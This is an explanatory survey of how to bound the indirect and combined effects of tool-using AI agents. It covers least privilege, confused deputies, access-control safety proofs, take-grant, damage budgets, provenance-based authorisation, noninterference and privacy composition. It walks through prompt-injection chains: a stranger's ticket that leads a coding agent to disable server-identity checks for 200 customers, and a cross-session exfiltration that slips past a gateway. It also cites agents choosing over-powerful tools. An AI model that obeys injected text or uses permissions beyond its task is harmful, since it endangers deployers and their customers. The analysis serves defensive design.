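# Bounding the indirect and combined effects of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them

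## Direct, indirect and combined effects

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can act on other systems as well as produce text. An agent may sort a mailbox, file tickets, edit code or book a flight. The deploying organisation is the company or public body that runs the agent, gives it access and acts on its output. A direct effect is a change the agent itself makes, such as deleting a file. An indirect effect is a change that another program, person or organisation makes because of something the agent did. A combined effect is the joint result of several agents, deployments or organisational acts, and it can differ from the sum of their separate results.

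Agents differ from earlier chatbots because they can act. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes generative AI as producing text, images and audio for people to use, and agentic AI as the same technology connected to software and able to plan and act without human intervention. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released that guidance on 1 May jointly with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and named both autonomy and interconnectedness as sources of new risk.

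*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. It plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. What the agent does next therefore depends on what it observes, some of which comes from strangers. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The report gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

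### Permissions, credentials and reach

A permission is an operation that a party may carry out itself. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) write each permission as a pair of an operation and its target, such as writing to one code repository. A credential is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it use a system, and it often carries far more permissions than the task needs. In their running example, a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with an older type of access token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one repository, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access.

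Reach is everything a party can bring about, directly or through others. It is never smaller than the party's permissions and often much larger. Parkinson and colleagues use an intermediate term, effective authority, for whatever an agent can cause the deployment to do, directly or through a credential or tool server available to it. Effective authority covers the company's own systems but nothing outside the company, such as a customer who installs its software.

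Delegation means passing a task, and some of the permissions for it, to another agent, program or person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, calls for permissions to narrow as a task passes down a chain, and suggests that systems may need separate rules about which permissions a delegating agent may hand on. If every handover narrows permissions and nobody in the chain holds permissions from elsewhere, the last agent can do nothing that the first could not, but those in the chain often do hold permissions from elsewhere.

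### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard rule for keeping permissions small, which is that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this limits the damage an accident or error can do, gives privileged programs fewer chances to interact in unwanted ways, and leaves fewer programs to audit for an investigator who suspects misuse. Engineers now use "blast radius" for the extent of the damage that one fault or compromise can do, and least privilege is usually the first step in reducing it.

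For agents, the rule applies in more places than a file's access list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what goes into the call (a recipient, a path, an amount), how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends permissions that match the current task. Under its proposal, developers build checks that run before a tool call, deployers decide when the agent must get fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms supply isolated environments to run it in.

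The rule is attractive because nobody has to predict the agent's behaviour. An agent cannot misuse a credential that the company never issued, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) predicts that this will hold as agents grow more capable. That seems right for credentials the agent never gets, but the agent could still misuse the permissions it has. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on what the messages contain.

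Practice also falls far short of the principle. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts and services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs attached to a repository) had more permissions than they needed. Agents do not reliably correct for this. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than the task required in over 30% of cases.

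### A support agent, 12 repositories and 200 customers

A hypothetical company sells software to other firms. Its support agent reads customers' messages and may write only to a ticket queue. A coding agent reads the queue and proposes changes in 12 code repositories, which an engineer approves or rejects. A build server publishes the approved code as a library, and 200 customers have set their systems to install each new version automatically.

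| Party | What it can change itself | What it acts on | Who can change the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | One ticket queue | Customers' messages | The company |
| Coding agent | Proposals in 12 repositories | Tickets | The company |
| Engineer | Approved code in 12 repositories | Proposals | The company, in part |
| Build server | The published library | Approved code | The company |
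| 200 customers | Their own systems | New versions of the library | Each customer |

The support agent's direct effects are limited to new or altered tickets in one queue. Suppose a stranger reports that the program crashes at login and says the fix is to turn off the check that verifies the server's identity. The support agent files a ticket. The coding agent treats it as an ordinary bug report and proposes the change in a shared module, and the engineer approves it at the end of a long day. By morning, 200 firms are running software that will connect to an impostor's server. The support agent's possible indirect effects therefore extend to 12 repositories and 200 customers.

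Nobody in this chain exceeded their permissions. Narrowing permissions at each handover would not have helped, because the support agent handed none over. The coding agent already had permissions for the repositories, and the ticket gave it a reason to use them. Security researchers call a privileged party that can be misused in this way a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents particularly susceptible, because developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

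A review that examines permissions one at a time is likely to miss the chain. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is composition. An agent's reach depends partly on the actions of other agents it can influence, here through a queue that one agent writes and another reads. The second is gatekeeping, where a party without access to a resource can still approve someone else's access. If the company replaced its engineer with a reviewing agent that could approve code but not write it, that agent's permissions would look modest, even though every change to the library would depend on it.

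The example is slightly ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues report, from conversations with industry up to mid-2026, that companies rarely connect agents across business functions on purpose. But agents working for different people do interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. A ticket queue can connect two agents in the same way without anyone intending to build a multi-agent system.

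### What the organisation adds

The company also acts on what the agent writes, in ways that software permissions don't describe. Suppose the support agent labels 40 tickets as a billing fault when the real cause was an outage at a bank. A manager reads the weekly summary and emails all 200 customers, asking them to re-enter their card details. This email depended on both the agent and the company, because the agent had no permission to send email and the company, which could have sent it at any time, had no reason to without the agent's labels.

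Staffing shows why such effects do not simply add up. The agent reports that ticket numbers have fallen by half, but part of the fall comes from merging different complaints that look alike. Relying on these reports, the company cuts the team that checks tickets from ten people to four. With ten checkers, somebody catches a wrong ticket the same day, so it is only a nuisance. If the tickets were accurate, the cut to four would only make customers wait a little longer. But when there are four checkers and some tickets are wrong, some of the wrong ones go to the coding agent unread, and the harm can far exceed the nuisance and the delay combined. An assessor who tested the agent with ten checkers could not have seen this harm.

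The effects of the mistaken email can also compound, with each effect causing further effects of the same kind. Customers write in to ask about the email, the agent files their questions as further billing faults, and the next summary shows a bigger problem than the last.

The agent contributes mostly speed and repetition. Reid and colleagues note that many running copies of one agent share any flaw in the original, unlike employees who think independently, and that a failure can spread through a system faster than a person can step in. The organisation contributes the staff, the money, the mailing list and its customers' willingness to do as it asks.

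### Why a list limits only the first step

The company can limit the support agent's direct effects by enforcing a list with one entry. For indirect effects, that list determines only where the chain begins, and the rest depends on what other parties hold and how they respond. The company can quickly remove the coding agent's access to four repositories, but it cannot make customers turn off automatic installation and may not know which of them have it turned on.

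The support agent's reach can also grow without any change to its permissions. If another team gives the coding agent access to a thirteenth repository next month, a ticket can lead to changes in 13 repositories instead of 12, and someone reviewing the support agent's access will find nothing new.

Saltzer and Schroeder described a smaller version of this problem. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever access file X, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who can make that change, and so on. Each of these steps is a setting in a computer, whereas some of the steps in the company's case are habits, such as how carefully an engineer reads code at the end of the week.

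Effects are harder to bound when they cross from one organisation to another. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation holds fewer of the controls in the second case than in the first, and fewer still in the third. Each organisation keeps its own logs and monitoring, which are not connected by default. Once an action has crossed into another organisation, the one where it began cannot reverse it alone, and the speed of any remedy depends on how quickly people or the legal system act.

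### Bounds and estimates

A bound is a limit that an effect cannot exceed if stated assumptions hold, whereas an estimate gives only a likely size. For the harmful library, the bound is 200 affected firms, assuming that only the 200 customers install it and none of them passes it on. If one customer has built the library into an app with 5,000 business users, the second assumption is false and more than 200 firms could be affected.

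Unlike the bound, an estimate for the same chain needs the probability of each step. Suppose trials showed that 1 malicious ticket in 50 led the coding agent to propose the harmful change, and that engineers approved 1 such proposal in 10. A malicious ticket would then succeed with probability 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500, and the expected number of affected customers would be 200/500, or 0.4. This average doesn't show that a ticket nearly always affects no customers but occasionally affects all 200. It also covers only one ticket. If an attacker sends 500 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (499/500)^500, or about 63%, while the bound remains 200 customers.

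The estimate also changes if people behave differently than they did in the trial. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure may not apply here, because clicking through a prompt differs from reviewing code. If engineers did approve harmful proposals at that rate, a malicious ticket would succeed about once in 54 attempts, and the expected number of affected customers would rise from 0.4 to about 3.7.

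A bound holds only if its assumptions do. Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme that would limit how much extra authority an agent can hold over any period, whatever the agent does. The scheme assumes that the component that issues credentials, the access checks at each resource, the stored policies and the log can all be trusted. It does not cover a compromised identity provider, or any credential or channel missing from the declared deployment. In the invented company, the ticket queue could easily be missing, since whoever set it up had support tickets in mind and probably never saw it as a link between two agents.

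Proofs and maps of permissions can support bounds on how far effects can go, provided their assumptions hold. Experiments, incident reports and statistics across many deployments mostly support estimates, and mathematical models of spread can yield either. Risk assessments draw on whatever evidence is available when an organisation has to decide whether to deploy.

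## Proofs about what permissions can lead to

Permissions change while a system runs. Owners share files, administrators add accounts, and an agent that starts a sub-agent creates a new party with its own permissions. To bound an agent's effects, a company needs to know which permissions could exist later as well as which exist now. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s.

They usually start from the access matrix, a table with a row for every party that can act (a subject) and a column for everything it can act on (an object). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Part of the matrix for the company with the support agent would look like this:

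| | Ticket queue | Shared module's repository | Published library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | write | | |
| Coding agent | read | propose | |
| Engineer | | approve | |
| Build server | | read | publish |

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models how such a matrix changes. Every change comes from a command, which checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed series of operations. An operation can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, one command might let owners share files. If Sam has the "own" right over a file, the command adds "read" to Joe's cell for that file.

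The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from the current access matrix, can put a given right into a cell that lacked it. A right counts even if it appears only for an instant, because that is long enough for a program to copy a file. Nearly every useful system is unsafe by this definition, since owners share things on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggested deleting every subject trusted not to pass the right on, then checking whether the remaining matrix is safe. That trust may be reasonable for a human colleague, but it is harder to justify for a coding agent, because a stranger can steer the agent by writing instructions in a ticket.

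### Why no algorithm can answer every case

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A fixed table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state for each combination of current state and symbol read. Some machines eventually enter a final state and halt, while others never do, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will halt.

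The proof turns an arbitrary Turing machine into an access matrix. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. If a cell holds the symbol X, its subject has a right called X over itself. If the head is at that cell and the machine is in state q, the subject also has a right called q over itself. A tape that reads W, X, Y, Z, with the head at the second cell, becomes:

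| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Suppose that when the machine is in state q and reads X, it writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The matching command takes two subjects and checks that one owns the other and that the owned subject has the rights q and X over itself. It then deletes q and X from the owned subject, gives that subject Y, and gives the owner p. Here s2 ends up with Y, and s1 has W and p, which matches the machine's move. When the head moves past the end of the used tape, another command creates a new subject with a blank symbol, so the matrix can grow with the tape.

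At most one command can apply at any moment, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right named after the final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that settled the safety question for every matrix could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

The result also holds for some individual systems. Harrison and colleagues obtained one fixed set of commands that simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program, so no algorithm can give the correct answer for every starting matrix under those commands.

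A company would usually ask a more specific question, such as whether the support agent will ever hold the propose right over one particular repository. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, proved that this version is undecidable too. They translated the general question into questions about a named subject, object and right. A method that could answer every such question could also answer the general one, so no such method exists. They also found two errors in the 1976 paper, though its main results stand. One error was in Harrison and colleagues' attempt to translate questions about a named object into the general question. The translation fails, and even a working one would not have shown that the named version is undecidable.

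People can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared this to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people routinely design unambiguous grammars by keeping to forms they can check. In practice, this means restricting how permissions can change before trying to prove anything about them.

| Restriction on the system | Can an algorithm always decide? | Difficulty |
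|---|---|---|
| None | No | |
| Each command performs a single operation | Yes | Polynomial time for a fixed set of commands; NP-complete if the commands vary |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes | Complete for polynomial space, so probably exponential time |
| Take-grant rules | Yes | Linear time |

The single-operation case is too narrow for most real systems, as Harrison and colleagues admitted. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations, and so does starting a sub-agent and giving it a tool. The case without creation is closer to practice, since every real computer has limited storage, but the answer may take far too long to compute.

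### Four rules and a fast answer

In the same year as the undecidability proof, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* sets the two results side by side. Their approach became the take-grant model, which draws subjects and objects as points and rights as labelled arrows. Only four rules can change the picture:

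- **Take:** a subject with the take right over another party can copy any right that party holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over another party can give it any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object and hold rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights it holds over something else.

In the invented company, the support agent has a write arrow to the ticket queue, and the coding agent has a read arrow to the queue and a propose arrow to the shared module's repository. Could the support agent ever acquire the propose right to that repository?

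If every take or grant arrow joins two parties that can both act, a simple search shows whether the support agent can acquire the propose right. The search starts at the support agent and follows take and grant arrows in either direction. If it reaches anyone with the propose right, the support agent can acquire it. The test is more complicated when take or grant arrows touch passive objects such as folders, but it still runs in linear time. This graph has no take or grant arrows, so the search goes no further than the support agent, which therefore cannot acquire the right.

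Now suppose a team gives the coding agent the take right over the support agent, so that it can open attachments that customers have sent. This looks harmless to the repository, because the new arrow runs from the coding agent to the support agent. But the search now reaches the coding agent, and the answer changes to yes. The permission can travel as follows:

1. The support agent creates a folder and holds the take and grant rights over it.
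2. The coding agent uses its take right over the support agent to copy the grant right over the folder.
3. The coding agent grants the folder its propose right over the repository.
4. The support agent takes the propose right from the folder.

The second and third steps need the coding agent's cooperation. The take-grant test covers everything that could happen if all parties cooperated. That may be too pessimistic for a group of careful employees, but it seems about right for agents that follow instructions in text they read.

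The earlier "no" is a real bound, because the support agent will never hold the propose right as long as those rules apply and nobody adds a take or grant arrow. But it doesn't stop the stranger's harmful ticket, which needs only the propose right that the coding agent already holds. Later versions of the model add links for information that passes from one party to another, as the ticket does. Parisel's influence graph for AI agents also records such links.

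### Permission and reach, now and eventually

Researchers on object capabilities formally distinguished permission from reach, which they called "authority". In an object-oriented program, a capability is a reference to an object, and one component can call another only if it has such a reference. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) traces both terms to Mark Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis, which introduced them informally. Drossopoulou, Miller and others later defined them exactly.

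An object's current permission covers itself, everything it holds a reference to, and whatever the variables of its running method refer to. Its current authority covers every object that running one of its methods could change, either directly or through any number of further calls.

Koepe gives an example with four objects. Object *a* stores a number. Object *b* has a reference to *a* and a method that increases the number, so *b* has both permission and authority over *a*. Object *d* has a reference only to *b*, but calling *b*'s method changes *a*, so *d* has authority over *a* without permission. Object *c* has a reference to *a*, but *c*'s method is empty, so *c* has permission without authority.

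The case of *c* arises because the definition counts only what the existing code does, whereas a party's reach normally includes whatever it is permitted to do itself. An agent built on a language model has no fixed code that rules out some uses of a tool, so a company should not expect an unused permission to stay unused.

Eventual permission combines the current permissions from every state that the program could reach, and eventual authority does the same for current authority. Both include only objects that exist at the start. For example, another team might open a thirteenth repository to the coding agent next month. The support agent's current authority extends to 12 repositories, but its eventual authority already extends to 13, provided the repository exists today and the model of the system includes the other team's power to grant access.

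Working out eventual authority requires knowing what the program can do, and nobody can list every response of a language model to every text it might read. Under Drossopoulou and colleagues' definitions, one can instead use a description of permitted behaviour that is looser than the program itself. If the program stays within the description, its eventual authority can't exceed what the description allows. The 2026 proofs for agents similarly leave the model's behaviour unspecified and rely on a separate checking system to limit which actions go through.

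### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy in 1988, using a case from a commercial time-sharing system. The operators had installed a Fortran compiler in a system directory and wanted it to record usage statistics there.

1. The operators gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory.
2. The same directory held the billing records, which ordinary users could not change.
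3. The compiler let each user name a file for debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed it.
5. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was acting partly for the user and partly for the operators, and the operating system could not distinguish between requests made in each role. Hardy's remedy was for the user to supply a capability instead of a file name. A capability is a reference, and this one would carry the user's own permission to write. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no such reference to it.

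*Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) defines the problem more generally. Each request starts with a set of privileges, which are pairs of an operation and a resource. A confused deputy arises when the request causes some later party to use a privilege outside that set. In Hardy's case, the user's request did not include the privilege of writing to the billing file, but the compiler held that privilege independently. Gallo's rule is that each step may carry only privileges that the previous step carried (C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Cₙ), so a privilege missing at the start cannot appear later.

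Capabilities alone don't always achieve this. According to *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (Gallo, 2026), Rajani, Garg and Rezk showed in 2016 that capabilities block an attacker who names a forbidden target, but not every attacker who controls a value, a branch in the program or its initial memory. The harmful ticket is closer to the attacks that capabilities don't always block, because the stranger never gives the coding agent a repository to write to.

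Gallo proves that no confused deputy of the defined kind can occur if three conditions hold. The model of the system must record every relevant cause of every protected effect, the system must check each of those effects, and no step between the request and the effect may add privileges. Where several causes meet, the next step may use only the privileges that all of them carry.

Under this rule, the coding agent could not propose a fix in response to a stranger's ticket, even an honest one, because the stranger has no privileges over any repository. To allow such fixes, the company would have to authorise an exception that combines the ticket with the coding agent's own privileges. The compiler would also need an exception to write its statistics while serving a user. Gallo's framework permits explicit exceptions like these, but the theorem does not cover what they allow.

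### A damage budget that shrinks with delegation

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies shrinking privileges to chains of agents and adds a budget for damage. A gateway outside the model checks every tool call. When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, the gateway sets the sub-agent's scope to the overlap between the parent's scope and what the sub-agent's role allows.

The company also gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1, written blast(r). Each party in the chain has a ceiling, β_max, and a running total of the budget already used, β_consumed. The resources that party p can still affect are:

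BR_max(p) = R(p) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_consumed(p)}

Here R(p) is the set of resources in p's scope. In words, p can affect any resource in its scope whose score fits within the remaining budget.

This set never grows as a task passes down the chain (Theorem 4.6). A sub-agent's scope lies within its parent's, its ceiling is no higher, and everything its parent has already used counts against that ceiling. Its remaining budget is therefore no larger than its parent's, and its parent could also affect any resource that it can.

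Suppose a lead agent may work in all 12 repositories. Its ceiling is 0.8 and it has used 0.2, which leaves 0.6. The shared module's repository has the highest score, exactly 0.6, so the lead agent can still change it. The lead agent now delegates to a sub-agent whose role covers six repositories: the shared module's, one with a score of 0.3, and four with 0.1 each. The sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.5 and inherits the 0.2 already used, so it has 0.3 left and cannot change the shared module. If each change uses up an amount equal to the repository's score, someone who took over the sub-agent could change either the repository scored 0.3 or three of those scored 0.1 before reaching the ceiling.

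If a sub-agent did not inherit the used budget, delegation could increase the possible damage. For example, if the lead agent had used 0.6, it would have only 0.2 left, but a sub-agent that started counting from zero would have 0.5.

The theorem does not require the budget to shrink, so a company could pass the full scope and ceiling to every sub-agent, and the set would stay the same size. The theorem also covers only one chain at a time. If the lead agent started ten sub-agents in parallel, each with 0.3 left, their total damage could reach 3.0 unless the gateway counted all ten against a shared budget.

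### What the damage scores have to get right

The theorem requires the gateway to use the same score for a resource throughout the chain, but the score need not be correct. If an administrator rated the shared module at 0.1 because it contains little code, the proof would still hold, and the sub-agent could change software that 200 customers install automatically. The result limits real damage only if the scores reflect real damage. Muruaga suggests deriving the scores from records companies already keep, such as asset classifications and business-impact analyses.

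Accurate scores can also go out of date when a new customer signs up. Adding scores assumes that the combined damage from several changes equals the sum of the damage from each. But two changes that are harmless separately may together disable a login check, causing more damage than the total recorded in the budget.

Muruaga handles some combinations with another rule, which lists pairs of actions that may not both occur in a session. For example, an agent that has read confidential documents may not then send an external message. If every forbidden outcome requires both actions in at least one listed pair, and the gateway checks actions one at a time, no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome. This too assumes that every forbidden outcome needs at least two kinds of action.

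In Muruaga's own tests on 544 data-theft cases from a public benchmark, the complete list blocked every attack, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing. Among the benchmark's attacks that cause harm directly, 60.4% succeeded even with the complete list, because a single permitted action was enough to cause the harm.

The proofs also assume that an attacker cannot compromise the gateway, forge its signatures or work across sessions. Muruaga tried an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another, and the gateway let it through, as the design implies. This gap is serious for the invented company, because the support agent's session ends when it files a ticket and the coding agent opens the ticket in a separate session. The support agent isn't among the coding agent's parents, so the support agent's small budget doesn't limit what the ticket can cause. Muruaga lists cross-session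 tracking as future work.

### Permission from everyone who influenced the action

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a system that could follow the ticket. It records who supplied the information behind each action and allows the action only if all of those people and agents have permission to perform it. If Ava asks an agent to create a calendar event, the system checks Ava's permission. If the agent has also read an outsider's document, the system checks the outsider's permission too, and refuses because the outsider lacks it. The system doesn't need to decide whether the document contained a prompt injection.

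They also show why the check must use information from outside the model. An agent might read identical text and receive the same request in two runs, even though an authorised employee wrote the text in one and an attacker wrote it in the other. A fixed rule that uses only the text and the request must give the same answer both times, so it will either allow the attacker's action or block the employee's.

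Theorem 1 states that no action will go through if someone who influenced it lacked permission for it. It rests on five assumptions, each of which could fail in the invented company:

| Assumption | A possible failure |
|---|---|
| Every action covered by the rule passes through the checking system | An engineer changes a repository directly from a laptop |
| The records identify everyone whose input influenced the action | The queue lists the support agent as a ticket's author and drops the customer |
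| The software applies the rule correctly | A bug skips one person in the list |
| The action carried out is the one checked, under current permissions | An administrator withdraws a permission just after the check |
| The records name at least one influencing party and contain no unknown authors | A ticket arrives with no recorded author |

Given these assumptions, the record includes everyone who influenced an action, and the system allows only actions that everyone on the record has permission to perform. In the last row, the system would refuse the action, so a missing author would block work but not weaken security.

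Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider accurate records the most contestable assumption. If Ava pastes an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as the author, the check will not account for the attacker. An attacker could also influence the agent by choosing which messages it sees. For example, an attacker who controls a message relay could deliver a trusted person's harmless message and hold back a second message that contradicts it. The records would show only the trusted author.

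If the company kept perfect records, the rule would stop the stranger's ticket, because the stranger has no permission to change the repository. It would also stop every genuine bug report from a customer. The company could let customers cause proposals but not publication. However, the customer who reported a bug would still count as an influence when the build server tried to publish the fix, so the rule would block it. Removing the customer from the record once an engineer had approved the code would let the fix through, but would break the assumption about records.

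Ordering tasks carefully can recover some of the lost work. Reading more material can only reduce what an agent may do, so an agent might finish a sensitive task before opening an outsider's document. That doesn't help when the task is to act on the document, as with a bug report.

The proof covers less than a working defence would need. Its permissions apply to kinds of action, so someone who may publish the library may also publish a bad version of it. The theorem does not cover messages, delegation, or trust between agents that delegate to or watch one another. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's benchmark runs involved only reading, so they did not test whether the system stops harmful changes.

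### When the next link lies outside the system

The company's gateway can check the build server's request to publish a new version of the library, but not the installations that follow, which happen on 200 customers' machines under the customers' own credentials. Muruaga's shrinking set contains only resources in the agents' scope, so it never included the customers' machines. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's theorem covers publication but not what customers' software does next. Gallo's theorem requires a record of every protected effect and its causes, which the company does not have for other firms' systems.

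In Muruaga's scheme, the library's damage score can account for harm to customers, but the number in the proof is an estimate for anything beyond the company's systems. The company might choose a high score because 200 firms install the library. If one of those firms has passed the library on to its own users, the score may be far too low, and the gateway will still enforce the same budget.

The company can still block a version at the gateway, so that no customer can install it from the company. Once the gateway allows publication, none of these theorems limits what follows. It is therefore worth putting the strictest checks on the few actions that affect people outside the company, such as publishing software, sending email and paying money. Muruaga's design requires a fresh approval for any action with a high enough impact score, and each approval works once, for that exact action. This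 would stop an agent from publishing something different from what the engineer saw, but it would not help if the engineer missed a problem.

In principle, a customer could run a similar checking system and continue the chain from the company's records. The customer would have to trust those records, and the company would have to trust the customer's system before claiming any bound on the result. With 200 customers, 200 more systems would have to work as described, plus those of anyone the customers pass the library to.

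A chain of effects can continue outside the system through the company's own employees. When the manager reads the weekly summary and emails all 200 customers, the mail server treats the message as an ordinary email from an authorised employee. Unless someone records that the support agent's labels prompted the email, the checking system has no basis for blocking it.

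## Proofs about information and total influence

The support agent gave the manager only information, and that was enough to prompt the mistaken email. A proof that limits effects like this has to cover either the information one party can get from another or the agent's whole effect on the world by any route, and researchers have tried both.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference in 1982. It separates a system's users into those who handle secrets and those who must not learn them. The system satisfies noninterference if nothing the secret users do changes anything the public users see. To check this, delete every secret input and run the system again:

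public output(all inputs) = public output(inputs with the secret ones deleted)

The equation must hold for every possible sequence of inputs. The owner decides which inputs count as secret by setting a security policy, which defines what public users may not discover (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997).

Suppose a bank among the company's 200 customers sends confidential reports of security flaws, and the company also runs a public status page. Under noninterference, the page would look the same whether or not the bank had sent any reports. Noninterference also covers indirect routes. If a report led the support agent to file a ticket, and the coding agent's work on that ticket delayed an update to the page, the system would violate noninterference even though every action was permitted.

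The 1982 definition assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Bishop (2009), in *Lecture 16*, calls such assumptions unrealistic because events in real systems happen at unpredictable times. Generalised noninterference allows for chance. It requires that, for any possible run and any change to its secret inputs, there is another possible run with the changed inputs and the same public events. A public observer therefore can't rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

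### Two secure agents that leak together

McCullough (1987) found in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* that two systems can each satisfy generalised noninterference but violate it when connected. The counterexample relies on counting messages, and a simplified version needs only two agents.

Suppose the support agent receives the bank's confidential reports and exchanges confidential messages with the coding agent. Each agent sends the other an unpredictable number of messages. At the end of the day, each publishes one word, "odd" or "even", to describe the total number of confidential items it has received and sent.

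Either agent is secure alone. If the support agent publishes "odd", the bank may have sent one report and the agent no messages, or the bank none and the agent one. The same reasoning applies to the coding agent. But every message between the agents counts in both totals, so the totals differ by exactly the number of reports from the bank:

| Bank's reports | Support agent's messages | Coding agent's messages | Support agent publishes | Coding agent publishes |
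|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | odd (3) | odd (3) |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | even (4) | odd (3) |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | odd (5) | even (4) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | even (4) | even (2) |

Anyone who compares the two words learns whether the bank sent an odd or even number of reports. If the bank never sends more than one a day, that reveals whether it sent one. Few companies would publish anything like this, but the same problem can arise whenever two outputs use the same randomness to hide the secret in each.

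This leak requires messages in both directions. If the coding agent sent its messages elsewhere, its total would contain a random part that the support agent's total lacked, and comparing the totals would reveal nothing. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback, and gave a way to preserve it when there is feedback. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a different property, restrictiveness, which is always preserved when systems are connected.

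The problem also affects working tools. *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, by Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, showed that two programs can be insecure when they run side by side, even if each satisfies the version of noninterference that several practical program checkers enforce. A company that checks each agent separately therefore also needs to show that the connections between them are secure, especially if the agents can question each other.

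Noninterference sets a bound of zero on influence, which is too strict for most of the company's work because customers' tickets are supposed to influence the code. It suits the few flows that the company wants to forbid entirely. The easiest way to achieve noninterference for those flows is to keep the secret away from the agent, since anything a language model writes after reading a secret might depend on that secret.

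### Adding up small leaks

Differential privacy allows some influence and sets a numerical limit on it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for publishing statistics about people. A program that publishes such statistics satisfies it at level ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so one person's record can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely.

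Publishers usually achieve this by adding random noise. Suppose the company publishes a weekly count of customers who reported a fault. One customer can change the count by at most one, so noise with an average size of 10 is enough for ε = 0.1. A true count of 40 might appear as 33 or 52.

Now suppose the company makes 100 such releases about the same customers. The factors multiply, so the epsilons add:

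100 × 0.1 = 10

This is the basic composition rule. It holds even if a reader chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved a tighter rule in 2010, now called advanced composition. For k releases, the total is:

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The extra term δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit. With δ = 0.00001, the company's total is:

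0.1 × √(200 × 11.51) + 100 × 0.1 × 0.105 ≈ 4.80 + 1.05 ≈ 5.9

The total is smaller because a release rarely reveals as much as it could in the worst case, and some releases mislead the reader, which partly cancels what others reveal. The advanced rule only helps when there are many releases. At these settings, the basic rule gives the lower total for up to 28 releases.

Even 5.9 is a loose limit. A reader who began with a 1% suspicion that a particular customer had reported faults could end up about 78% sure, compared with 99.6% under the basic rule. But it does bound the combined effect. The sum is valid because the publisher counts every release and knows each one's worst case in advance. That worst case applies whatever else the reader knows, so combining releases can't produce an unexpected result like the one with "odd" and "even".

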